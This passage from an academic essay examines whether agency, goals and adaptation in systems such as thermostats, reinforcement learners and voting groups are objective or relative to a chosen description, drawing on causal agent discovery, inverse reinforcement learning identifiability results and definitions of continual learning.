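### What happens when variables are missing

A researcher has to list the variables before the experiment starts. Suppose they record the mouse's choice and the footprints it leaves on the ice, but not where it ends up or whether it gets the cheese. Changing how well the ice takes footprints doesn't change what the mouse does. The model has no other variable between the mouse's choice and its goal, so the algorithm finds no decision and therefore no agent.

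Leaving out other variables changes how the remaining ones are labelled. Kenton and colleagues imagine three people who study how a thermometer comes to give correct readings. In the process they study, a designer draws a blueprint, someone builds a thermometer from it, and its readings are correct or not.

| Variables in the model | Labelled a decision | Labelled a utility |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, thermometer, correctness | Blueprint | Correctness |
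| Thermometer, correctness | Thermometer | Correctness |
| Blueprint, thermometer | Blueprint | Thermometer |

The second result looks odd, since nobody thinks that thermometers make decisions. It arises because the first two models define the thermometer's mechanism differently. With the blueprint included, the mechanism is the way a blueprint becomes a thermometer, which stays the same whatever scale people use for temperature. Without the blueprint, the mechanism is which thermometers get made, which depends on the scale because a designer would have taken it into account. The second model still includes the designer's work implicitly, in the variable for the thermometer.

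Kenton and colleagues conclude in the journal version of their paper that discovering an agent is "relative to a frame – a choice of variables that appear in our causal model" (quoted by Abel and colleagues).

The conclusion doesn't rest entirely on the choice of variables, although Abel and colleagues say it does. Once someone has chosen the variables, whether the mouse changes its rule when the cheese moves doesn't depend on the frame. The examples are also weaker evidence than they first appear. All three models of the thermometer contain an agent, and they differ only in where they place its decision and its goal. The model with the footprints contains no agent, but only because it leaves out everything the mouse cares about. Similarly, a doctor who never takes a patient's temperature won't discover a fever, but whether the patient has one doesn't depend on the doctor's choice of instruments.

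Abel and colleagues need two plausible models, one with an agent and one without. A thermostat comes closer to providing such a pair.

### The thermostat and the people who designed it

Suppose someone replaces the heater in a house with a cooling unit and leaves the thermostat as it is. When the room gets cold, the thermostat switches the unit on, and the room gets colder. The thermostat doesn't adapt to the change in what its output does, so by Kenton and colleagues' definition it isn't an agent. But if the designers had known from the start that the unit would cool, they would have wired the thermostat to switch it on when the room got hot. The thermostat taken together with the process that created it does adapt, so by the same definition the two together are an agent.

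During reinforcement learning, a program changes its policy in response to reward. Developers usually freeze the policy after training, and it then keeps doing what used to work even if its actions start to have different effects. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the training process as an agent but not, in general, the frozen policy it produces. They regard this as an insight, since simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them. Knowing what developers trained a frozen policy to do can help show what it is likely to aim at.

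The thermostat example may be partly a boundary problem, since the thermostat and the thermostat with its designers could be counted as two systems. But the same question comes up even when the boundary stays fixed, because the experimenter also has to decide what counts as a system's rule and what counts as a single action under that rule.

Large language models, for example, look like frozen policies because their developers normally fix the numerical weights before release. Yet a model that reads during a conversation that the heater now cools can change its advice. Its rule has then changed, and for the right reason, if the rule is the way it behaves in this conversation, but not if the rule is the computation fixed by the weights. In *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) in effect take the rule to be the behavior. They base their notion of "functional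 agency" on Kenton and colleagues' definition, but make it a matter of degree and also require some representation of how actions lead to outcomes. They exclude the thermostat, without considering its designers, and credit language models with "contextual" adaptation, which doesn't change the weights.

The choices of whether to include the creation process and where to locate the rule support Abel and colleagues better than the missing variables do, because both options are reasonable in each case and the verdict differs between them. However, these choices concern how long the experimenter waits for a response and what the response should come from, not which quantities to include in the description.

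### Levels of abstraction

The idea that agency depends on a choice of description is older than causal methods for finding agents. *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (Floridi and Sanders, 2004) argued that whether something is an agent depends on a level of abstraction, which is the set of features someone has chosen to observe. At a given level, an agent must be interactive (it changes state in response to a stimulus), autonomous (it can change state without a stimulus) and adaptable (it can change the rules by which its state changes).

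Autonomy in this sense is close to being the source of one's action, and it could vary with the level. For example, a thermostat might have a built-in timer that turns the heating on at six in the morning. Someone who observes only the temperature and the heating sees the thermostat change state without a stimulus, while someone who also observes the timer's signal sees the switch respond to one, and neither is mistaken about the device.

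Floridi and Sanders wanted to show that animals, organisations and software could be moral agents without free will or mental states, and they accepted that this would enlarge the class of agents. Their method of levels of abstraction doesn't require that conclusion. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008), a reply concerned with the responsibilities of computer scientists, used the same method to highlight differences between human moral agents and computers. If the level is a free choice, people can each choose one that gives the answer they want, so it matters whether one level can be checked against another.

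### When a group counts as one agent

Kenton and colleagues' procedure for finding agents can give different results for the same system, depending on which variables the model includes. For example, a common design in reinforcement learning splits a learner into an actor and a critic. The critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and the actor takes the action with the highest prediction. The critic's utility is highest when its predictions are accurate, and the actor's utility is the predicted reward. If the model includes all of these variables, the procedure finds two agents, neither of which has the actual reward as its utility. If the model includes only the action, the resulting state of the world and the reward, the procedure finds a single agent that pursues the reward.

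Kenton and colleagues say that both models are accurate and that the second is just less detailed. But they reject another model, which treats the critic as an agent and the actor as a mere mechanism. That model looks reasonable, but it would lead a researcher to wrongly conclude that the system isn't trying to influence the state of the world. Running the procedure would have exposed the error.

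They gave no argument that the single-agent model is accurate. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) supply one in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*. They worry that several simple AI systems might together form an agent with goals that none of them has alone. They say that one may model a group as a single agent when doing so correctly predicts what the group does, including what it would do after an intervention. Their formal test starts with a detailed model and a rule for translating its variables and interventions into those of a simpler model. The simpler model is a valid abstraction if intervening in the detailed model and then translating the result always gives the same answer as translating the intervention and applying it in the simpler model.

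A few made-up numbers show why the actor and critic pass. Suppose the world can be in state 0, where reward comes with probability 0.2, or in state 1, where it comes with probability 0.8. Action 0 leads to state 1 half the time, and action 1 leads there nine times out of ten. A well-trained critic predicts

- 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5 for action 0;
- 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.74 for action 1.

The actor therefore takes action 1. A single agent that wanted the reward would calculate the same two numbers and choose the same action. Swapping the reward probabilities of the two states changes the predictions to 0.5 and 0.26, and both the actor and the single agent switch to action 0. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the match holds for all values of these probabilities, provided the critic always predicts as well as possible.

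Their framework also limits how much the choice of description can change the verdict. Any variable counts as an agent if it can be given a constant utility function, since every action is then equally good. So they define a non-trivial agent as an agent that behaves differently in at least two sets of circumstances. They then prove that parts can't form a non-trivial agent, however they are grouped, if each follows a fixed rule that nothing else in the model can change. This holds when every intervention in the simpler model that describes the group corresponds to one on the parts, and the simpler model keeps all the information on which the group acts.

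For groups whose parts do adapt, the result depends on how the parts interact. Jørgensen and colleagues simulated 1,000 citizens across five countries, with each country's citizens voting on how much to pollute. They changed the citizens' preferences, as a tax or a campaign might, and tested how well a model that treated each country as one agent predicted the new pollution levels. The baseline assumed that pollution would stay at its previous level (or its previous average, where chance was involved).

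| Voting rule | Error with countries as agents | Baseline error |
|---|---|---|
| Payments make it worthwhile for citizens to report their preferences honestly, and the country does what is best for them in total | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| The country follows the median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| The country follows one citizen picked at random | 5.077 | 4.645 |

The first rule was bound to do well, because the citizens' utility functions add up to one of the exact form the model assumed for a country. The median vote's success is more informative because nothing guaranteed it. The third rule did worse than the baseline. Under that rule, the country follows the wishes of a different person each time, so treating it as one agent with stable preferences doesn't help to predict what it will do. The simulation is deliberately simple, but its result doesn't fit the idea that calling a country an agent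 is merely a way of looking at it. Whether the description worked depended on the voting rule, which is a fact about the country.

In a smaller example of theirs, two players each get 1 if both choose option 0, 2 if both choose option 1, and nothing otherwise. A single agent making both choices would always pick option 1 for both. Two players who each respond only to the other's choice can get stuck on option 0, because neither gains by switching alone, so the pair isn't one agent. If each player instead assumes that the other will follow, they always choose option 1, and the pair does count as one agent. The verdict changes here because the players reason differently, while the description of them stays the same.

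### Are some variables better than others?

People who think agency is invariant could reply that a list of variables is legitimate only if each variable can be measured and changed in a well-defined way. Kenton and colleagues give modellers much the same advice. It should be fully clear how to measure and intervene on each variable and its mechanism. A variable's possible values must cover every case without overlapping, and no value of one variable may logically exclude a value of another. So a model can't include both the room's temperature and whether the room is above 65 degrees, because nobody could set the first to 60 and the second to "yes".

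These rules exclude some bad models, but they still allow several good models of the same system. All three models of the thermometer pass, because we can measure and change the blueprint, the thermometer and the correctness of a reading. Both models of the actor and critic also pass. In *Towards a Grounded Theory of Causation for Embodied AI*, Cohen (2022) makes the more basic complaint that existing causal frameworks give no guidance on which variables to choose and don't specify which physical changes count as interventions.

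Replacing a thermostat's heater with a cooler is a well-defined intervention, but doing it before the designers start work is a different experiment from doing it afterwards, with a different result. Kenton and colleagues require an intervention that the agent's policy can respond to, so the experimenter must already have some idea of whose response to look for.

Perhaps a further rule could choose among the models that remain. One option is to call something an agent if at least one legitimate model labels it as making a decision. The mouse would then still count as an agent even if someone recorded only its footprints. However, the thermometer would also count, because of the model that omits the blueprint. The opposite option is always to trust the more detailed model. Under this rule, the thermometer loses its label once the blueprint is included, but the rule also splits the actor and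 critic into two parts that don't pursue the reward. Applied to a person, it might lead to a model of individual nerve cells. Jørgensen and colleagues mention the view that human minds are themselves made up of smaller agents, in which case no level of description is privileged.

Appealing to well-defined interventions therefore doesn't make agency invariant, at least not without a better rule than these two. But it does make the choice of variables much less arbitrary than Abel and colleagues suggest. Two people who describe a system with different variables can test whether one description is a valid abstraction of the other, and a simple model that fails this test against an accurate detailed one is wrong. They can't determine by experiment which of two accurate models to use to decide whether the thermostat is an agent.

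## Can behaviour show whether a system has a goal, and which one?

Two people can agree on what counts as part of a thermostat and which variables describe it, and still disagree about whether it has the goal of keeping the room at 20 degrees Celsius or only switches a heater on and off. Abel and colleagues think behaviour can't settle this, because we can describe any system with outputs as if it were pursuing a goal. They claim that for nearly all such systems, whether the goal is meaningful depends on a reference point "whose choice is arbitrary".

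### Three goals for one thermostat

Suppose a room is always at 19, 20 or 21 degrees. Each minute it gets one degree warmer if the heater is on and one degree colder if the heater is off, within those limits. The thermostat switches the heater on at 19 and 20 and off at 21. Here are three utility functions for one day, with x₁, x₂ and so on again standing for the temperatures:

- the zero function: U = 0, whatever happens;
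- the twenty-degree function: U = −( |x₁ − 20| + |x₂ − 20| + … );
- the copying function: U = the number of minutes in which the output is the one this thermostat would give.

The thermostat maximises all of these functions. No device can score more than 0 on the zero function. No other device could do better on the twenty-degree function either, because the thermostat brings the room straight back to 20 from 19 or 21 degrees, and at 20 either output moves the room one degree away. On the copying function, the thermostat scores a point every minute by definition.

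The zero and copying functions don't depend on anything specific to heating, so anything that produces outputs has a version of them. Abel and colleagues give the example of a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees, which fits the goal of setting the room to 20 degrees. Similarly, a rock fits the goal of rolling down a hill, or of convincing everyone who sees it that it is a rock. They ask what makes goals like these meaningless and others meaningful.

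### Working backwards from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer a system's reward function from its behaviour. In 1964 the engineer Rudolf Kalman asked whether one could recover the cost function a controller was minimising by watching it work, and economists took up similar questions in the 1970s. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) that finding a reward function that reproduces an agent's behaviour often isn't enough, because predicting what the agent will do when its environment changes may require its actual reward function. They add that Stuart Russell had already observed in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments* (1998) that behaviour doesn't determine a single reward function.

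Andrew Ng and Russell then worked out exactly which reward functions fit a given policy, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). If *R* lists the reward for each state, the policy π is optimal when, for every action *a*,

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹*R* ≥ 0.

P_π and P_a are tables of the probabilities of moving from one state to another, under the policy and under action *a*. The term (I − γP_π)⁻¹*R* is the expected total discounted reward from each state under the policy. The condition therefore means that taking a different action once and then returning to the policy would not increase this total from any state. A reward of zero everywhere always satisfies the condition, because it makes the left-hand side zero. If some other *R* satisfies it, so does twice *R*, or *R* plus a constant.

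Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward function under which the observed policy beats its alternatives by the widest margin. Researchers have since proposed other criteria for choosing among reward functions that explain the behaviour equally well. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still calls the problem ill-posed, and selects a reward function by assuming that most of its entries are zero or that they follow a simple pattern. Abel and colleagues mean criteria like these when they say that an observer has to bring in a principle from outside.

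### What a change of environment reveals

Much of this ambiguity comes from watching a system in only one environment. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe an agent that always takes the shortest path through a maze to a square *x*. The agent may care only about *x*, or it may also like a square *y* on the way. An experimenter can distinguish these explanations by moving the walls so that *x* is 11 steps away and *y* is 4. If the agent now goes to *y*, it values *y* too, and the experimenter has learned something about how much.

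An experimenter who can rearrange the environment at will provably needs few experiments to work out how much an agent values each state. The experimenter first finds the agent's most and least rewarding states by offering choices between pairs of states. For each remaining state, the experimenter then offers a choice between staying there and a gamble between the best and worst states. If the agent is indifferent when the gamble has a 30% chance of the best state, it values the state at 0.3 on a scale from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. One experiment can test many states, so the number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states and of the precision required.

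The zero function still fits the agent's behaviour in every maze, because every action is optimal when all rewards are zero. Amin and Singh handle this by requiring only that their method succeed when the true reward function isn't constant. That looks like the kind of outside principle Abel and colleagues describe, but it is a small concession, because the zero function would have fitted just as well if the agent had done the opposite in every maze, and so can't be used to predict what it will do in the next one.

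With people, an experimenter can also change a task's rewards. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) assumes that a person has her own fixed reward for each state, between −1 and 1, and that each task adds a known bonus or penalty. She can stay in a state or leave for a reference state worth 0. If she leaves when the penalty is 0.5, her own reward for staying is at most 0.5. If she stays when the penalty is 0.25, it is at least 0.25. Each task halves the range of possible rewards, and one task can test every state at once, so ten tasks narrow each state's range from a width of 2 to about 0.002. Only a constant added to every state's reward remains undetermined, and it does not affect what she would do in any task.

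The proof assumes that she always acts optimally for the sum of her own reward and the bonus, and that the experimenter chooses the tasks. If the same task comes up every day, watching her reveals nothing new. The method also needs a subject that takes on the bonus as an extra goal, so it can't be used on a thermostat.

### Valuing the action or the result

Cao and colleagues get a similar result without bonuses, by assuming something about how the agent chooses. In their model, an agent picks better actions more often but never exclusively:

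π(*a* | *s*) is proportional to exp( Q(*s*, *a*) / λ ),

where Q is the total discounted reward the agent expects after the action (including a small bonus for keeping its choices varied), and λ, which the observer knows, sets how random the choices are. Under this assumption the zero function no longer fits everything. An agent with no preferences would choose all its actions equally often, so a device that usually switches on in the cold can't be maximising zero.

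Many reward functions still fit. Cao and colleagues prove that for any function *v* of the state, however arbitrary, exactly one reward function both produces the observed policy and has *v* as its value function:

*f*(*s*, *a*) = λ log π(*a* | *s*) + *v*(*s*) − γ E[ *v*(*s*′) ].

An invented example illustrates this freedom. Suppose a room is either cold or warm. Switching a device on makes the room warm in the next minute, and switching it off makes the room cold. Let λ be 1 and γ be 0.5, so that a reward one minute away counts half as much as one now. One device gets 1 point whenever it switches on. Another gets 2 points for each minute it spends in a warm room. For the second device, switching on earns 2 points a minute later, which are worth 1 point now. Both devices therefore switch on 73% of the time, although one is rewarded for the action and the other for the warmth.

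| | Device rewarded for switching on | Device rewarded for warmth |
|---|---|---|
| Heater, γ = 0.5 | 73% | 73% |
| Heater, γ = 0.9 | 73% | 86% |
| Cooler instead of heater, γ = 0.5 | 73% | 27% |

*How often each device switches on.*

Changing either the discount factor or the environment separates them. Cao and colleagues prove that this works in general. If two agents' environments or discount factors differ enough (they give an exact condition), either the agents' policies determine a shared reward function up to a constant, or no reward function fits both. The second possibility matters for the claim that any system can be described as pursuing a goal, because it means some behaviour fits no reward function of this kind. In the example, if replacing the heater with a cooler changes a device's odds of switching on in a cold room, it has to change them by the same factor in a warm room.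 A device that reacts to the replacement only when the room is cold isn't maximising any such reward function.

Someone still has to know that the agents share a reward function, or that one agent's reward function stayed the same between environments, and recent work hasn't removed the need for such assumptions. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) repeats that no amount of data from a single environment can distinguish reward functions like the two in the example. It adds that one environment can be enough if the reward depends only on the state, which in the example means assuming that the device's reward depends only on temperature. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the limit to much more general sets of states and actions. It also allows for rewards in situations that never arise, which behaviour gives no information about.

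It can be possible to predict an agent well without knowing exactly what it wants. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) looks for a reward function that leads to roughly the same responses from the players as the exact one would. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, reports a 2022 proof that if the observed environments are varied enough, what someone learns from them carries over to new ones even when the reward function isn't fully identified.

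### What the thermostat's behaviour shows

These methods do not show that the thermostat has a temperature goal. When someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat responds to each temperature as before. If its outputs are slightly random, so that Cao and colleagues' theorem applies, the only reward function that fits both houses is λ log π(*a* | *s*) plus a constant. This rewards each output according to how often the device already produces it, so it is the copying function in another form. If we allow only rewards for temperatures, as Amin and Singh would, then in the room with three temperatures a reward fits both the heater and the cooler only if it is the same at 19, 20 and 21 degrees.

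So changing the effects of a system's actions, which is how Kenton and colleagues find agents, also separates the twenty-degree function from the trivial ones. If a goal predicts what the system will do after such a change, it is more than a redescription of behaviour, whether or not anyone finds that goal useful or interesting. The rock isn't trying to reach the bottom of the hill, because it doesn't go round a wall in its way.

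Abel and colleagues could reply that "output whatever this device outputs, in any house" still fits the device everywhere, but an observer has to watch the device in each house first. A better reply is that the result depends on which environments the observer tries. An observer who assumes the thermostat wants 20 degrees will predict it correctly in a draughty house or a mild winter, but incorrectly once there is a cooler. People are also predictable only within limits. The observer has to choose how wide a range of conditions a goal must cover, but the system's behaviour then determines whether a given goal covers it.

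### Separating a goal from the way a system pursues it

All these results assume that the agent chooses well, or badly in a known way. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops this assumption. People misjudge, forget and procrastinate, so an observer has to infer both what a person's goals are and how she pursues them. The paper models how she pursues them as a planner, a function *p* that takes a reward function *R* and returns a policy. An explanation of a policy π is then a pair (*p*, *R*) with *p*(*R*) = π.

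Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner connects them. The proof takes a line. Let *p* be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. Every goal is then compatible with everything a person does. For the thermostat, the possible explanations include these:

| Goal | Planner |
|---|---|
| Keep the room at 20 degrees | Chooses the best output for the goal |
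| Keep the room away from 20 degrees | Chooses the worst output for the goal |
| None (everything scores 0) | Follows the thermostat's rule whatever the goal |
| Output what this thermostat outputs | Chooses the output with the highest immediate reward |
| Never output what this thermostat outputs | Chooses the output with the lowest immediate reward |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the last three pairs degenerate. Observing behaviour in new environments doesn't help resolve this kind of ambiguity. Someone who seeks warmth both in a house with a heater and in one with a cooler could still want to be cold and always choose the worst action for getting cold.

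Armstrong and Mindermann prove that preferring simple explanations doesn't help exclude the odd pairs. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that writes out a description of something. To illustrate the proof with made-up numbers, suppose the shortest program for a person's policy is 1,000 bits long and each simple operation adds 50 bits.

1. Applying the planner to the goal gives the policy. A program for any pair that fits, plus 50 bits, is therefore a program for the policy, so no such pair can take fewer than 950 bits.
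2. A simple recipe turns the policy into a degenerate pair, for example "follow this policy whatever the goal". A degenerate pair therefore takes at most 1,050 bits.
3. So the degenerate pairs are within 100 bits of the simplest pair that fits.
4. Reversing both the goal and the planner is also a simple operation, so a sensible explanation and its exact opposite have almost the same length.

The argument depends on the programming language, because one could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is a single symbol and all the others are very long. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict the result to "reasonable" languages, in which the operations above are short.

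They also conjecture that the sensible explanation of a person is longer than the degenerate ones, so a preference for simplicity would count against it. Their main reason is that a sensible explanation has to include a lot about the person's biases, such as why an irrelevant number affects what she will pay for chocolate more than what she will pay for wine. A thermostat has no such biases, and "keeps the room at 20 degrees" is about as short as any rival explanation, so simplicity neither favours the degenerate explanations nor rules them out.

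The difference between the pairs can matter a great deal to someone who wants to help. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post about the result, points out that when two physical theories make identical predictions, it makes no practical difference which is right. But a person who wants to be warm and a person who wants to be cold need opposite kinds of help, even if they behave identically.

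### A hidden fact or no fact?

The argument of Abel and colleagues requires that there be no fact about which goal a system has until a frame of reference is chosen, just as there was no fact about whether a faint star belonged to Orion until astronomers agreed on borders for the constellations. But the results they cite on inverse reinforcement learning assume that the agent has a true reward function, and are about whether an observer can recover it. Such results can show that the observer will fail, but not that there was nothing to recover. Similarly, scales can't show whether a sealed two-kilogram parcel contains one heavy book or two light ones, but there is still a fact about what is inside.

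Getting from one claim to the other requires the premise that only behaviour could make it true that a system has one goal and not another. Abel and colleagues don't argue for this premise, and Armstrong and Mindermann give an example that counts against it. Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, which loses only if Bob has the two remaining tens. Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice calls, so the hand ends and the winner takes the money. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and have concluded from his confidence that he has the tens. The call is the same either way, but which procedure led to it is a fact about Alice. If she wants the money, she estimates her chances from the cards and calls if they are above half. If she wants to flatter Bob, she estimates them from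 his manner and calls if they are below half.

Reading a goal off a procedure takes some interpretation too. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that it works only if we are right about what the procedure's variables stand for, and the variables in a brain aren't labelled. That makes the goal harder to find, but the two procedures still differ however their variables are labelled. Other things that might fix a system's goal include its evolutionary history and its need to keep itself in existence.

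Some of the rival explanations may also be less serious than they look. If having a goal means steering outcomes toward it, then a system that reliably keeps a room at 20 degrees can't have the goal of keeping it away from 20 degrees and be choosing the worst output every time. The meaning of "goal" rules out that explanation without any arbitrary choice, but it doesn't settle harder cases. A beginner who loses every game of chess is still trying to win, so an account of goals has to allow for failure, and someone has to decide how much. Armstrong and Mindermann think that people share assumptions about this which they didn't learn from observation, and that this is why they often agree about what others want.

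The thermostat is the best case for Abel and colleagues. It contains a sensor, a setting and a switch, and nothing else that could make it true that the device wants 20 degrees rather than merely follows its rule. Once we know how it responds to draughts and coolers, whether we say it has a goal may well be a choice of words. But their claim covers nearly all input-output systems, including Alice, and in her case the results show only that her goal can be hard, or even impossible, to infer from her behaviour.

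## When does a change in behaviour count as adaptation?

The last of the four conditions on agency is that an agent pursues its goal adaptively, and people again disagree about whether a thermostat meets it. A thermostat's output changes when the room gets cold, but it responds to a cold room the same way every winter. Abel and colleagues argue that any policy that always gives the same output for the same input counts as adaptive in one frame and fixed in another.

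### Adaptive to what?

The idea comes from control engineering. In *On the definition of adaptivity* (1963), Lotfi Zadeh held that every system is adaptive with respect to something. He thought it mattered what a system is adaptive to, not whether it is adaptive.

*Adaptive Control Theory*, an encyclopaedia article, treats adaptation as a relation between a controller, the system it controls and the controller's purpose. A designer or observer assigns the purpose, so whether a controller is adaptive depends on their point of view. But once people agree on a point of view, they can use well-defined procedures to find out how adaptive the controller is.

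Smith, Sanders and Winter's *Designing adaptive systems using teleo-reactive agents* defines adaptation in terms of a list of legitimate states, in which the system and its surroundings are as someone intended, and a particular disturbance from outside. The system is adaptive to that disturbance if it always returns to a legitimate state in a finite number of steps, provided the disturbance doesn't happen again.

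Suppose the room is always at 19, 20 or 21 degrees Celsius, and the legitimate states are those in which it is at 20 or 21. If a draught cools the room to 19, the thermostat brings it back within a minute, so the thermostat is adaptive to draughts. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the room drops to 19 and stays there, so the thermostat isn't adaptive to that change.

Both results are the same whoever checks them. Like "soluble", "adaptive" seems to be incomplete until we specify what it is relative to, in this case a set of disturbances. Salt dissolves in water and not in oil, and neither fact depends on the chemist. Zadeh's remark therefore gives only weak support to the claim that adaptation depends on a frame. Someone still has to choose which disturbances a system must cope with before it counts as adaptive without qualification. That standard can be very low. The encyclopaedia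 article's example of the weakest kind of adaptation is a shoe that adapts to the shape of a foot.

### How a thermostat can learn forever

Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, provide the stronger argument. They ask when a system has changed its behaviour at all, and answer by comparing it with a reference set of behaviours, which they call a basis and write as Λ_B. Each member of the basis is a policy. (They call every policy an agent, whether or not it has a goal.)

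A learning rule σ selects a member of the basis for each record *h* of what has happened so far. The basis generates an agent λ in an environment *e* if some learning rule reproduces what λ does:

λ(*h*) = σ(*h*)(*h*) for every record *h* that can occur.

Their Theorem 3.1 states that for any agent λ and any environment *e*, there are infinitely many bases Λ_B such that

1. λ is not a member of Λ_B, and
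2. Λ_B generates {λ}, the set containing only λ, in *e*.

So one can describe any agent as switching among behaviours other than its own, but this doesn't settle whether the switching ever stops. An agent "sometimes reaches" a basis if, after at least one possible record, it acts like a single member of the basis from then on. *Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025) restates this informally as the point at which the agent stops learning. An agent is a continual learning agent relative to a basis if the basis generates the agent but the agent never reaches the basis.

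Suppose the basis has two members, "always on" and "always off". In the three-temperature room, the thermostat acts like "always on" at 20 degrees and like "always off" at 21. The room goes back and forth between those temperatures for as long as the heater works, so the thermostat never settles on either member and counts as a continual learner. If we add the thermostat's own rule to the basis, the thermostat matches that rule from the first minute and has nothing to learn. *Adaptive Control Theory* makes the same point about a simple servo, a device that corrects its output to follow a signal. The servo counts as an adaptive controller if the basis contains only fixed output voltages.

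The theorem holds for every agent because its proof constructs a basis to fit each one. For a broken thermostat that is always on, one member of the basis could be "on in even-numbered minutes, off in odd ones", and another could be the reverse. Switching between them every minute produces a constant "on", so the broken thermostat is a continual learner too. But this basis resembles the copying function discussed earlier, because someone had to look at what the device does and then invent behaviours that combine to produce it. The thermostat's output also still doesn't depend on the temperature, so the basis doesn't capture adaptation in the sense that matters for agency.

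To show that an agent can count as adapting relative to one basis and not another, Abel and colleagues need both the theorem and a simpler result from the 2023 paper, that an agent always reaches any basis that contains it. Relative to a basis that contains an entire backgammon program, including its learning procedure, the program never changes its behaviour, however much its play improves.

These are both poor choices of basis. In the 2023 paper, Abel and colleagues admit that the basis is mathematically arbitrary, and they conjecture that any definition of continual learning will need some arbitrary reference object. But they argue that the choice is not arbitrary in practice, because memory, computing power and the design of the system constrain it. For a neural network, the obvious basis has one behaviour for each setting of the weights, and training is the rule for switching between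 these behaviours.

They illustrate the value of a sensible basis with an experiment on Q-learning, an algorithm that learns from experience how good each action is. The simulated environment had ten versions with different layouts and rewards, and a 0.001 chance of switching version at each step. One learner updated its estimates at a constant rate, while the other gradually reduced its rate to zero. Over 250 runs, the first earned more reward on average. Relative to the fixed policies that both learners search through, the first keeps searching and the second stops, and here that difference affects how much reward they earn. The 2025 paper cites the theorem but omits this defence, and calls the choice of reference arbitrary.

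### Three classes of system

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025) object to making agency a matter of perspective, so in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* they look for a test that depends on the system's own dynamics. They sort systems into three classes and propose that only systems in the third class can be agents, though not all of them are.

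Class I systems react without memory:

R(t) = α(t) I(t) + ε(t).

I is the input, R is the output and ε is random noise. The gain α may change over time, but it can't depend on the input. Class II systems have memory, but they transform their input by a fixed rule *T*:

R(t) = *T*[I(t)] + ε(t).

Class III systems change their own rule. A second equation gives the next rule as a function *G* of the present rule and the latest output:

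R_t = *T*_t[I_t] + ε_t,

*T*_{t+1} = *G*(*T*_t, R_t).

The simulations covered one system from each class. The "thermostatic switch" multiplies its input by one of two gains. The memristor, an electrical component, has a resistance that depends on the voltage or current previously applied to it. The "memristive bioreceptor" is a memristor with an extra mechanism that slowly adjusts the strength and offset of its input, using averages of its recent activity. Nerve cells adjust their sensitivity in much the same way.

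The researchers ran three tests. First, they plotted output against input while a sine wave drove each system. For the two memristive devices, the plot covers the last 50 seconds of a 130-second run. Second, they raised the frequency of the input from 0.1 to 10 cycles per second and estimated the gain by fitting a straight line to each 4-second stretch, moving forward about a second at a time. Third, they used an input that jumps between positive and negative values and measured how far the output's sign changes lagged behind the input's.

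| Test | Thermostatic switch | Memristor | Memristive bioreceptor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output plotted against input | Two fixed gains | A loop that retraces itself | A loop that shifts over time |
| Gain as the frequency rises | Constant | Constant after settling | Falls for about 5 seconds, then rises clearly at around 30 to 40 seconds |
| Lag | Zero | Small, with a constant size | Small, but steadily growing |

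The three systems do behave differently, although Kagan and colleagues say they aren't trying to quantify adaptivity precisely. They acknowledge that a varying gain can be a sign of either memory or adaptation, so the gain test can't separate Class II from Class III. For example, they list the RC low-pass filter, a simple circuit that passes slow signals and weakens fast ones, as a Class II system. If such a filter has a cutoff of 1 cycle per second, its fitted gain falls from about 0.99 at the start of the sweep to about 0.01 at the end, although the filter's rule never changes. Driving the filter at a steady frequency is a better test, because its loop and lag stop changing once it has settled.

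### Is a weight part of the rule or part of the memory?

A more serious difficulty is that the line between the second and third classes depends on how someone writes the equations. Take a learner with a single weight *w*, which multiplies its input by *w* and then corrects the weight to bring its output closer to 1:

R_t = *w*_t I_t,

*w*_{t+1} = *w*_t + ½(1 − R_t).

Suppose the weight starts at 1, and the input is 2 for two steps and then drops to 1.

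| Step | Input | Weight | Output | Next weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.875 |

This looks like a Class III system. Its rule is "multiply by 1" at the first step and "multiply by 0.5" at the second, and each new rule depends on the old rule and the latest output. But one can also call the weight a memory, *m*, and write a single rule that takes the memory and the input and returns an output and a new memory:

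F(*m*, I) = ( *m*I, *m* + ½(1 − *m*I) ).

F is the same at every step, so the learner is now a Class II system. Both descriptions give exactly the numbers in the table.

The rewriting also works in the other direction, as the paper's own memristor example shows. At any moment, the memristor's rule is to divide the voltage by its present resistance, which gives the current, its output. An internal state determines the resistance and changes at a rate that depends only on its present value and the current. So the next rule depends on the present rule and the output, as the Class III equations require. Kagan and colleagues anticipate this objection and place the memristor in Class II because the form of its law and the constants in it stay fixed. But their bioreceptor's adjustments also follow fixed formulas with fixed constants.

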